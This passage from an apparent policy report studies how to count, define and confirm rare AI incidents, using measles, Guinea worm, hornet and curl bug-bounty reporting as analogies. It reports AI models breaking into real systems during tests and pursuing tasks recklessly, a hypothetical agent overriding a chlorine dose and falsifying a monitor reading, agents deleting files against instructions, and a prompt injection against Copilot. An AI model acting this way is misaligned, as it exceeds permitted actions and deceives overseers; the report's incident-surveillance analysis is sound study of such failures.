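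The estimate is unstable when incidents are scarce. If A has four incidents, B has three and two appear in both, the estimated total is six. With one match instead of two, it is twelve, and with none, the formula divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Chapman, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, gives 5.7, 9 and 19 for the same cases. It always produces an estimate, but a single match still changes it a great deal.

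The method also assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Two databases that draw on the same news break this assumption. Suppose 100 incidents happen and newspapers cover 30 of them. Database A includes 24 of the 30, database B includes 21, and about 17 are in both. The estimated total is 24 × 21 / 17, or about 30, which misses the 70 incidents that no newspaper covered. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many of their sources, so an estimate from their overlap would probably be too low.

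Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. It rises to 42 if analysts fail to recognise five of the 17 shared incidents. This is a risk with the OECD monitor, which can split one event into several entries when articles about it appear more than four days apart.

An experiment with AI agents shows how much the choice of sources matters. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) repeatedly shut down the software that forwards an agent's logs, causing records to be lost, and then estimated how many actions the agent had taken. The estimate used two kinds of activity log and the final state of the system the agent had worked on. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems; counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to about 90%. Without the final state, the interval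 contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs had lost records during the same shutdowns, much as two databases miss the same incidents when no newspaper covers them.

An analyst may not be able to tell from the interval that the method has failed. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more records of actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was hardly wider than before. Anyone using the method therefore has to consider how the sources work to judge whether they miss the same cases.

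Researchers use related methods where no complete record can exist. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates the number of fatal incidents at sea by comparing which of several reporting systems recorded each known incident, with separate estimates for different groups of incidents. A news-based database of AI incidents would be better paired with insurance claims or hospital records than with another news-based database.

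### Which AI incidents are rare in late 2026

Most of the recorded harm from AI is not rare. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, 43% of which involved malicious use. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that tracks cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI, lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. In September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents.

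The table combines these figures with estimates from Mengesha and colleagues and with incidents described earlier.

| Kind of incident | Recent figures | Rare? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots responding badly to suicidal users | About 4 million US conversations in 2025, up from 2.4 million | No, but falling per relevant conversation |
| Investment scams using AI | About 4,400 US complaints in 2025 mentioned AI | No; most fraud victims never complain |
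| AI-assisted cyberattacks | 177 published reports in 2026 to 17 November | No; reports are growing fast |
| Self-driving car crashes | 1,021 US reports in 2025, up from 537; 5.4 per million miles, down from 9.4 | No, but falling per mile |
| Security incidents with AI agents | Tens of thousands under investigation | Not in number; rate unknown |
| Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors | Two documented US cases in 2024 | Unknown |
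| Claude models breaking into outside systems during tests | Four found in a search of about 481 million transcripts | Apparently |
| A model escaping control and killing someone | None known | Never observed |

Many of these figures depend on who publishes reports as well as on what happens. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its largest block of entries comes from one independent research site and that none of its counts estimates how often incidents occur. Companies contribute little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved, and the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them there. Only 57 of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* have reports from two or more independent publishers. AI companies and security firms mainly see attacks on their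 own products and customers, so their reports would rarely overlap even if they missed few attacks. The low overlap is therefore weaker evidence of unseen attacks than it would normally be.

Some common harms are hardly ever reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that gradual harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. A low count is therefore weak evidence that such a harm is contained. Surveys of users would measure it better.

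AI incidents may be becoming rarer relative to use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of incidents with an index of usage and found that usage was rising substantially faster. However, the incident index is noisy because it mixes actual harms with attempts that companies blocked. The same pattern would appear if a smaller share of incidents were being reported.

It may be too early to call any of these failures rare. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind what AI systems can do. Several breakouts came to light only in 2026. According to *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during cyber tests that involved real external systems.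 If laboratories are still discovering what their agents did months ago, a low incident count may mostly reflect how little they have looked.

The objection is right about AI agents' forbidden actions as a whole, which cannot be called rare on present evidence. It is weaker for particular kinds of incident. Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry, acknowledges in his commentary *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most of the incidents in the Axios report are not known to have caused real-world harm. Forbidden actions can be common even if they rarely cause serious harm, so an office has to check separately whether each kind of incident is rare or merely unreported. If it counts few serious harms, it still needs evidence that someone would have noticed others.

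An office also has to distinguish incidents that are rare per session from those that are few in number. Suppose 30,000 forbidden actions happen in 3 billion sessions, or one in 100,000. The monitor from the previous section has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be true, and the laboratory would need good triage. But its reviewers would have about 27,000 true alerts to learn from. Break-ins to outside systems are both rare per session and few in number, so reviewers have hardly any to learn from.

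## Defining, confirming and discarding a suspected incident

Reviewers with few real cases to learn from depend on written definitions. In disease elimination programmes, doctors use a wide definition to decide which patients to report as suspected cases, and investigators use a strict one to decide which of those patients to count as confirmed.

The definition of a suspected case is wide because, when a disease is near elimination, missing a case is much worse than wrongly suspecting one. The definition of a confirmed case is strict because wrongly confirming one can set off an emergency response and make it look as if the disease has returned. Writing both definitions down also helps keep reviewers from unintentionally widening what they count as an incident as real ones become rare.

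### A measles report from suspicion to verdict

Suppose a doctor in a country where measles no longer circulates sees a child with a fever, a rash and a cough. The doctor may think measles unlikely, but the child meets the definition of a suspected case, so the doctor reports the case and sends a blood sample to a laboratory. The laboratory tests it for IgM, an antibody that appears soon after infection.

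Mulders's *Challenges for accurate case classification in elimination settings*, which gives guidance to an international network of measles laboratories, makes confirmation the default when a result is positive or borderline. The laboratory can then discard the case only if the investigation meets set criteria for a false positive or a reaction to a recent vaccination. The laboratory normally discards a case with a negative result, unless the doctor took the blood before antibodies had formed.

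Sometimes a patient with suspected measles is never tested because the family moves away before anyone takes blood. Measles programmes in the Americas have classified such patients separately, as "clinically confirmed", and treated each one as a failure of surveillance. Measles has been neither shown nor ruled out in these patients. If programmes discarded them, a country could report zero cases by not testing anyone.

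An AI incident office can use its unresolved reports in the same way. Suppose two laboratories each receive 200 reports in a year and confirm none. One discards 197 and leaves three unresolved, while the other discards 110 and leaves 90 unresolved. Both have zero confirmed incidents, but the second could have had dozens of real ones. If it files its 90 unresolved reports as discarded, outsiders can no longer see this difference.

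Investigators should also record what each discarded case turned out to be. The Pan American Health Organization's field guide *Measles Elimination* (2005) has an annex for the diagnoses of discarded cases. Unlike a bare total of discarded cases, a list of their diagnoses is evidence that someone investigated them.

### When the confirming test is usually wrong

Confirmatory tests lose predictive value as a disease becomes rare, just as monitors do when failures are rare. In the Ontario study, which covered 2009 to 2014, only 17.4% of positive measles IgM results were true positives. Mulders gives a figure of 3.6% for rubella, a similar illness.

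A fairly good test can produce results like these. Suppose it detects 90% of measles infections and wrongly flags 3% of other patients. If seven of every 1,000 patients tested have measles, the laboratory gets about six true positives and 30 false ones, so about 17% of its positives are true. The Ontario researchers suspected doctors had ordered some tests for healthy people, which would have lowered that percentage further. Testing only patients who meet the definition of a suspected case would help, but Mulders warns it would not solve the problem.

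Investigators therefore add evidence of other kinds:

- **Virus detection.** A genetic test called RT-PCR looks for the virus itself in a swab or other specimen.
- **A second blood sample.** A rise in IgG, a longer-lasting antibody, between the two samples supports a recent infection.
- **Exposure.** Investigators ask whether the patient has travelled to a place with measles, met someone who had it or lives near an outbreak.
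- **Vaccination.** About 5% of people get a rash 7 to 14 days after a measles vaccination, and the IgM test can't tell this reaction from an infection.

A positive RT-PCR result is strong evidence for measles, but Mulders warns against discarding a case on a negative result alone. Suppose that, in the invented example, RT-PCR detects the virus in 80% of true cases and almost never in anyone else. Of the 36 patients with positive antibody tests, six have measles, and RT-PCR detects five of them. The other 31 patients test negative, including one who has measles.

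Recent vaccination isn't enough to discard a case either, because a newly vaccinated child may also have caught measles. Investigators can discard the case if the laboratory sequences enough of the virus to identify the vaccine strain. Otherwise, they can discard it only if the rash fits the usual reaction to the vaccine and the child had no possible exposure to measles.

An AI laboratory faces the same problem when an authorised security test triggers an alert about hacking. Most such alerts are harmless, and the test explains why the model was attacking something. But the Claude models that broke into outside systems were also taking part in authorised tests, so a reviewer has to check that the model attacked only the intended targets before discarding the alert.

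### When a photograph is enough

The UK has simplified how it confirms sightings of the yellow-legged hornet, an invasive insect that preys on honeybees. From 2026, officials no longer routinely send hornets and nests to a laboratory, according to *Yellow-legged hornet, also known as Asian hornet* (2020, updated until late 2025) by Defra, the environment department. Defra made the change because suspected sightings have increased and officials have become skilled at identifying the hornet in the field. Specialists can usually confirm a sighting from a clear photograph, which lets them respond faster.

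This works because a clear photograph shows the features that separate the hornet from its look-alikes, whereas a photograph of a rash doesn't separate measles from other infections, even for an experienced doctor. Judging cases by eye also takes practice, so a team that sees one real case a year would have little basis for dropping laboratory tests.

The change removes a routine check on how often the specialists are wrong, although officials could restore it by sending a random sample of hornets to the laboratory. The change also makes the record harder to interpret, because a rise in confirmed sightings in 2026 could come partly from easier confirmation.

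Some AI failures are like the hornet in that a reviewer can confirm them directly, for example by looking up a court case to check whether a chatbot invented it. For common harms such as AI-enabled fraud, an office can estimate the number of real cases by checking a sample of reports. A claim that a model deceived its developer is more like measles, because the visible behaviour has several possible explanations and reviewers see few real examples.

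### How four definitions treat one event

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly in whether someone must have been harmed. Wei and Heim list seven choices in designing a reporting system, including how far a risk has to materialise.

The AI Incident Database has the widest definition of the four compared here. Its editors accept an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. Self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights qualified. The word "alleged" means an entry need not be a confirmed incident. The editors class harms that have yet to occur or be detected separately, as "issues".

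The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses.

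The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an AI failure as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment.

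California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury;
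4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The fourth item does not require harm, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

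To compare the definitions, suppose that an AI agent built on a frontier model helps run a town's waterworks, and that EU law classes the agent as high-risk. Its operators have forbidden it to change the chlorine dose without approval. The agent changes the dose anyway and sends the developer's monitor a false reading to hide the change. An engineer notices within ten minutes, before any water leaves the plant. The table classifies this event and two variations.

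| Version | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The engineer catches the change in time | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard | Not a serious incident | Reportable if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| There is no false reading, but the water puts three people in hospital | Incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Reportable if the unapproved change counts as loss of control |
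| The model sends the false reading in a test designed to provoke deception | At most an issue | Hazard, if it could plausibly lead to harm | Not a serious incident | Not reportable |

The SB 53 column depends on judgement. The law doesn't define loss of control, so lawyers could argue over whether one forbidden change to a chlorine dose qualifies. A false reading about a town's drinking water might show an increased risk of mass injury, but a coding agent that hides a failed test probably wouldn't.

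Definitions based on harm miss failures that are successfully contained. Suppose a company's agents delete files against instructions 100 times a month, and the company then introduces backups that restore the files in 98 of those cases. An office that counts only harm sees incidents fall from 100 to two, although the agents misbehave as often as before. Customers are better off, but the lower count doesn't show how much they now depend on the backups, and the harm would return at once if the backups failed.

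A laboratory should therefore collect near misses and forbidden actions even if no law requires it to report them. It can keep a separate count of serious harm for regulators. SB 53's deception clause is also valuable because it makes a warning sign reportable before anyone is hurt. However, a developer can comply only if it detects the deception, and deception by its nature makes detection harder.

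### Raising the threshold for crash reports

Regulators sometimes narrow a definition to reduce the number of reports. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems since 2021. In June 2025, it set a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for reports of minor self-driving crashes, which companies previously had to report however small the damage. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing, and gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes.

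The regulator now receives fewer reports of minor crashes, and companies have more time to establish the facts before reporting. But minor crashes are useful because they are numerous. A car that misjudges the distance to parked vehicles may scrape several before it hits a person, and under the new threshold some of those scrapes go unreported. The loss is greater for driver-assistance systems, because the unreported crashes can include ones that leave a car undriveable.

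The change also makes the trend harder to interpret. Reported self-driving crashes in the US fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, but the rule changed halfway through 2025. If 30% of crashes cause less than $1,000 in damage, the new threshold would remove about 15% of the year's reports, cutting the rate from 9.4 to about 8.0 even if the cars were no safer. Most of the fall would still need another explanation, such as safer driving or weaker reporting.

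An office that raises its threshold can avoid this confusion by counting its old reports again under the new rule, if they contain enough detail. Otherwise, it can apply both rules to a sample of new reports for a few months and measure the difference. It can also let people voluntarily report events that they no longer have to report.

### What evidence settles a report

Once an office has defined an incident, it needs evidence to decide whether a reported event qualifies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the useful evidence into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The table shows which parts of this evidence help answer which questions about the AI agent that appears to have deleted a customer's files.

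| Question | Useful evidence | A finding that would discard the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the event happen? | The state of the storage before and after, and the storage system's own records | The files were never deleted |
| Did the agent do it? | Activity logs with times, session identifiers and the permissions used | A colleague's script deleted the files |
| Was it harmful or forbidden? | The full instructions, any approvals and the customer's account | The customer asked for the deletion and lost nothing of value |
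| Why did it happen? | The model's written reasoning, its version and settings, recent changes, and reruns | None, because an event can be real even if its cause is unknown |

Reviewers need the full transcript, because an extract can make a permitted action look forbidden. For example, it might show a deletion but leave out the customer's approval an hour earlier. Reviewers also need evidence from outside the agent, such as the storage system's records, because the agent's account may be wrong.

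Public databases rarely have such evidence. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories described this risk but didn't show whether the assistant mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An outside analyst could therefore confirm that the vulnerability existed but not what caused it.

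Even developers can lose the evidence if a report arrives late. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some approved customers opt out of storage. Reports of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database took 170 days on average. If reports about AI agents took as long, the 30-day storage period would end months before anyone looked for the logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent handles financial decisions.

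Repairs can also destroy evidence. After a serious incident, a company wants to change the system immediately to prevent another. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, the AI Act bars a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. Such changes include updating the software, changing log files and turning off monitoring tools. A laboratory can reduce the conflict between repairing the system and preserving evidence by saving a copy of the model version, settings and logs before it repairs anything.

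Reproducing an incident is persuasive evidence that it happened, but failing to reproduce it proves little, because AI models can behave differently each time they run, even from the same starting point. In one of the break-ins, a Claude research model recognised a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions each time, it stopped in only 5.5% of the runs. At that rate, an investigator who made ten reruns would have a 57% chance of never seeing the model stop, and would need 53 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A reviewer who discards a report after three failed attempts to reproduce the incident may therefore be discarding a real one.

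### Confirming the event and its cause separately

Those break-ins also show that the cause of a confirmed event can be disputed. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, six days after a search of old transcripts had identified the incidents. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The model was told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

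The events were well established. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

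Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main problem was the faulty test setup and not the models' own tendencies. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic also found it hopeful that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped after identifying its target as real.

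In September, Anthropic changed its view and called the behaviour misaligned. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had said. The new assessment compared the models' reasoning with other evidence:

- Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time. They judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions.
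- Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to uploading the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, as before.
- When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to do so.

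The second experiment is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it honestly thought they were simulated, strong evidence that they were real should have made it more cautious. The third experiment supports part of the July explanation, because the model mostly held back once it could not doubt that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their task recklessly.

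The reruns may not match what would have happened in the real tests, because Anthropic edited the transcripts and often used AI to simulate the systems' replies and grade the results. Anthropic also described its evidence from inside the models as only weakly suggestive. It was investigating its own products on both occasions, but the September view is somewhat more credible because it is less flattering. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to carry out its own investigation.

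The two explanations are also compatible. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet, so the misconfiguration was a cause by the standard in the EU's draft guidance. Even with the misconfiguration, a better-behaved model might have stopped, which would make the misalignment a second cause. Isolating the tests fixes the misconfiguration, while changing how models are trained addresses the misalignment, so a database that allows only one cause per incident will lose one of these lessons.

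The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, shows how an early explanation can become part of the record. The monitor's AI-generated reasoning classified the break-ins as an incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential", and that classification still holds. The reasoning also attributed the break-ins to a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments, an explanation that is incomplete after the September assessment.

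An incident record should therefore give the event and each proposed cause a separate status. One classification scheme used in the AI Incident Database, described by Paeth and colleagues, similarly separates what is known about a technical cause from what is only likely. The law also allows later corrections. The AI Act lets providers submit an incomplete first report if necessary to meet the deadline, and California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

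A fourth break-in shows why it is useful to record an event separately from its cause. It took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic disclosed it in September, the company had confirmed the event and notified those affected, but had not yet studied the model's behaviour in as much depth as in the other three cases. The accurate entry at that point was "event confirmed, cause unresolved".

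## Keeping people reporting when most reports are mistaken

Even an office that checks its reports carefully depends on people who keep sending them, though nearly all turn out to be wrong. The UK's campaign against the yellow-legged hornet shows that the public will do this. By early September 2024, people had sent about 10,000 reports that year through a smartphone app called Asian Hornet Watch. Specialists had confirmed 25 of them and the rest were native insects, according to UKCEH (2024), the research centre that helped launch the app.

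Sightings peak in autumn, when colonies are largest. By the end of the year, the app had brought in nearly 30,000 reports. About 70 were credible, and they led officials to 24 nests, according to *Yellow-legged Hornet monitoring and eradication in the UK* (2025), a post by the Animal and Plant Health Agency. That is one nest for every 1,250 reports, but checking a report takes less work than checking a trap. In spring 2024, the agency's inspectors checked traps more than 14,000 times and caught 13 queens. At about 40 traps a day, that took some 350 working days, whereas a specialist can dismiss a photograph of the wrong insect without leaving the office.

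*Public reporting is essential for controlling the invasive yellow-legged hornet* (Warren, Budgey and colleagues, 2025) simulates how the hornets spread through Great Britain and how many person-days officials would need to find and destroy the nests. In the simulations, the work exceeded the available staff time after three to seven years if nobody reported, but officials could keep up for at least ten years if the public and beekeepers did. How much longer they could keep up depended on how likely people were to report, how many observers there were and how many new hornets arrived each year.

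APHA's *Every sighting matters!* (2026) publicised this modelling and asks people to report even when they are unsure. It also warns that hornets could settle unnoticed in thinly populated regions, including parts of Wales, because fewer people are there to see them. A lack of reports from rural Wales is therefore weaker evidence that hornets are absent than a lack of reports from Kent. Similarly, a lack of reports about AI agents is weaker evidence that they haven't failed when they run overnight with nobody watching.

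Reporting has not kept the yellow-legged hornet out. There had been 62 sightings and 16 nests by 23 July 2026, about as many as at the same point in the record year of 2025, according to *Landscapers urged to look out for yellow-legged hornets* (2026), a notice from the trade association BALI.

### Paying for confirmed cases

The hornet campaign relies on goodwill, but disease programmes have paid for reports. In 1978, the year after the last known natural case of smallpox, the World Health Organization (WHO) offered $1,000 to the first person to report an active case, if a laboratory confirmed it.

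Since 2014, the Guinea worm programme has likewise paid people who report an emerging worm if a laboratory identifies it as a Guinea worm. People catch this parasite mainly from drinking water, and about a year later a worm emerges through the skin. Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, put the number of human cases at an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 and 15 in 2024. The count for 2025 was ten, according to WHO's *The Global Health Observatory*. Dogs and other animals now carry most of the remaining infections, so there are also rewards for reporting infected animals.

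A reward can only influence people who know about it, so the programme surveys residents to find out how many do. The table combines figures from The Carter Center (2026), which leads the programme, with older ones from *Progress Toward Global Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease) Eradication, January 2023–June 2024*.

| Country | Reward for a human case | Reward for an infected animal | People who knew of the rewards |
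| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cameroon, 2025 | $162 | $16 | 71% in one district |
| Mali, 2023 | $340 | $20 | 84% in areas under active surveillance |
| South Sudan, 2023 | $750, raised from $375 | $375 | 66% where the disease was endemic, 21% in other areas at risk |

South Sudan's 21% is worrying because the areas at risk are where a new outbreak could begin.

These surveys also help interpret a fall in reported cases. In Chad, the share of people who knew of the rewards fell from 62% in 2024 to 55% in the first half of 2025. Reported animal infections in the first half of 2025 were 44% lower than a year earlier. Even if only people who knew of the rewards reported, the fall in awareness would have cut reports by about 11%, so most of the decline needs another explanation.

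It is harder to show that the money itself brings in reports. South Sudan's human cases rose from two in 2023 to six in 2024, around the time the country doubled the reward. But it was also expanding its surveillance, and there may have been more disease.

The programme also logs every rumour, meaning any unchecked report of a possible infection, and records whether someone investigated it within 24 hours. National programmes investigated more than a million rumours in 2025, nearly all of them within that time. Cameroon logged 4,707 rumours and investigated 82% of them on time, leaving about 850 that it investigated late or not at all. A count of confirmed cases would not reveal this weakness.

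Countries reported 550 infected animals in the first half of 2025. Even if the second half brought as many, only about one rumour in a thousand was true. Local staff rule out most of the false rumours without a laboratory. In the first half of 2025, the laboratories received 738 worm specimens from people and animals, and 90% were Guinea worms. Specimens from people more often turn out to be something else. Of the 41 that arrived in 2024, 20 were Guinea worms, and the rest included other parasites and five pieces of animal tissue.

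The programme pays only for confirmed cases, so the rewards cost very little. If it had paid South Sudan's $750 reward for each of the ten human cases in 2025, it would have spent $7,500. Nearly all the expense is in checking rumours, so a programme can afford to raise its reward as cases become scarcer.

### How curl's bounty attracted false reports

The software project curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, had a much worse experience with rewards. Its small team of maintainers used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws that the team confirmed. In 2025, many people began reporting flaws that an AI model had made up. By early July, about 20% of the year's reports were what the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called "AI slop", and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities, according to his post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

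According to the technology news site LWN, Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project shut the bounty down at the end of January 2026.

In March, curl resumed taking reports through the HackerOne platform, but offered no money for them. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports of invented flaws had practically disappeared by April. The table shows his approximate figures and what they imply.

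| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports a week | 2 | 4 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15–16% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities a week | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Other reports a week | 1.9 | 3.4 |

Stenberg attributes the improvement to better AI tools rather than to the end of the bounty. When a reader asked what had changed, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People were still using AI to write their reports, but the AI had become better at finding real flaws. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 25 other projects told him they had seen the same trend, which the end of curl's bounty could not have caused. Ending the bounty may still have put off some of the worst reporters.

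Even though the reports were better, maintainers had more mistaken ones to reject than before and six times as many real flaws to fix. They stopped accepting reports for the whole of July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The feared backlog did not appear. Seven reports came in the first week of August, including one confirmed flaw of low severity, according to Stenberg's weekly note of 8 August. But the pause also made July's record useless as evidence, and Stenberg acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited.

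Stenberg's note of 24 October said that about ten reports a day were arriving. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he announced that people should now post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that outsiders could help check them. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. The change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, but Stenberg thought people were unlikely to publish serious ones by mistake, because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

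### When a reward buys detection

Both curl and the Guinea worm programme paid only for confirmed reports, so paying this way doesn't by itself keep false reports away. The sender of a false report earns nothing, but that is little deterrent if the report took no effort to write.

Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 for a confirmed flaw. A researcher who spends ten hours on a report, at $50 an hour, uses $500 worth of time and should send it only if it has at least a 50% chance of being right. If an AI tool cuts the work to six minutes, the cost falls to $5, and it pays to send anything with more than a 0.5% chance. If reports have only about that chance of being right, the project receives 199 false reports for each real flaw. If rejecting each one takes two hours, maintainers spend about 400 hours to find one flaw, and the senders do none of that work.

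Guinea worm rumours also take little effort to send and are nearly always wrong, but the programme employs local staff who can dismiss most of them quickly. At curl, by contrast, only a handful of experts could judge a report, and much of their work was voluntary.

A laboratory could sensibly reward customers for reporting that an agent had deleted their files, because it could usually check the claim against its own logs in minutes and at its own expense. Rewards for spotting a model that deceives its developer are riskier, because each claim could take an expert days to assess. Researchers could also provoke the behaviour to claim the money, so the laboratory would have to record such cases as test findings rather than count them as incidents. For common harms such as AI-enabled fraud, a reporting office already has more cases than it can examine, and paying for reports would mostly lengthen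 the queue.

### What people notice and monitors miss

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. They found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software.

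In 14.5% of the serious incidents the researchers studied in depth, a model ran normally but gave bad answers. Users often noticed these cases, which a monitor that checks for errors and delays can't detect.

Human reports were also less likely than the monitors' alerts to be false alarms (6.6% versus 11.0%), but they took longer to resolve and went to the wrong team more often.

Most of these incidents were slow or failed services, which are common and easy to see, so a laboratory should not expect 93% of reports about a rare failure to be true. The study also does not show that the incidents people reported would otherwise have gone undetected, since a monitor might have caught some of them later.

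### Rules for users, employees and outside researchers

An AI laboratory receives reports from people with different knowledge and incentives, so the same rules would not suit all of them. A user sees what went wrong but not the logs, an employee may have caused the problem, and an outside researcher may be looking for a reward. The table suggests a starting point for each.

| Rule | Users | Employees | Outside researchers |
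| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | A receipt, then the verdict | The verdict and any changes made | The verdict with reasons |
| Protection from blame | If they broke a usage rule | For honest mistakes | For testing within published limits |
| Minimum evidence | Roughly when it happened | None for a first report | A full transcript and the settings |
| Identity | Their existing account | Anonymous if they wish | Verified before any payment |
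| Limit on open reports | A few | None | A few, or more by agreement |

Feedback is meant to show people that someone read their report and to teach them to spot look-alikes. Under curl's disclosure policy, a person acknowledges every report and the team explains each rejection. UKCEH has received more and better photographs of suspected hornets as its app has matured. Neither example shows that feedback improved reporting. A laboratory could test this by explaining the verdict to a random half of the people whose reports it discards, then comparing how many in each half report again. Individual replies take a lot of time (two minutes for each of 30,000 hornet reports would come to 1,000 hours), so most people would have to get standard explanations of the most common look-alikes.

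Public credit is a cheaper reward than money. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. Like a bounty, a leaderboard can lead people to file reports just for the reward, so it should count only the reports that editors accept.

Protection from blame matters most for employees. Chen and colleagues attributed 12.7% of the serious incidents at Microsoft to operators' errors and another 13.1% to incorrect settings, which were typically human mistakes too. In about a quarter of cases, the person best able to explain the incident may therefore have caused it. This is good evidence that employees have a reason to stay silent, and confidential reporting schemes in aviation are based on the same reasoning. It does not show how many employees would speak up if protected from punishment.

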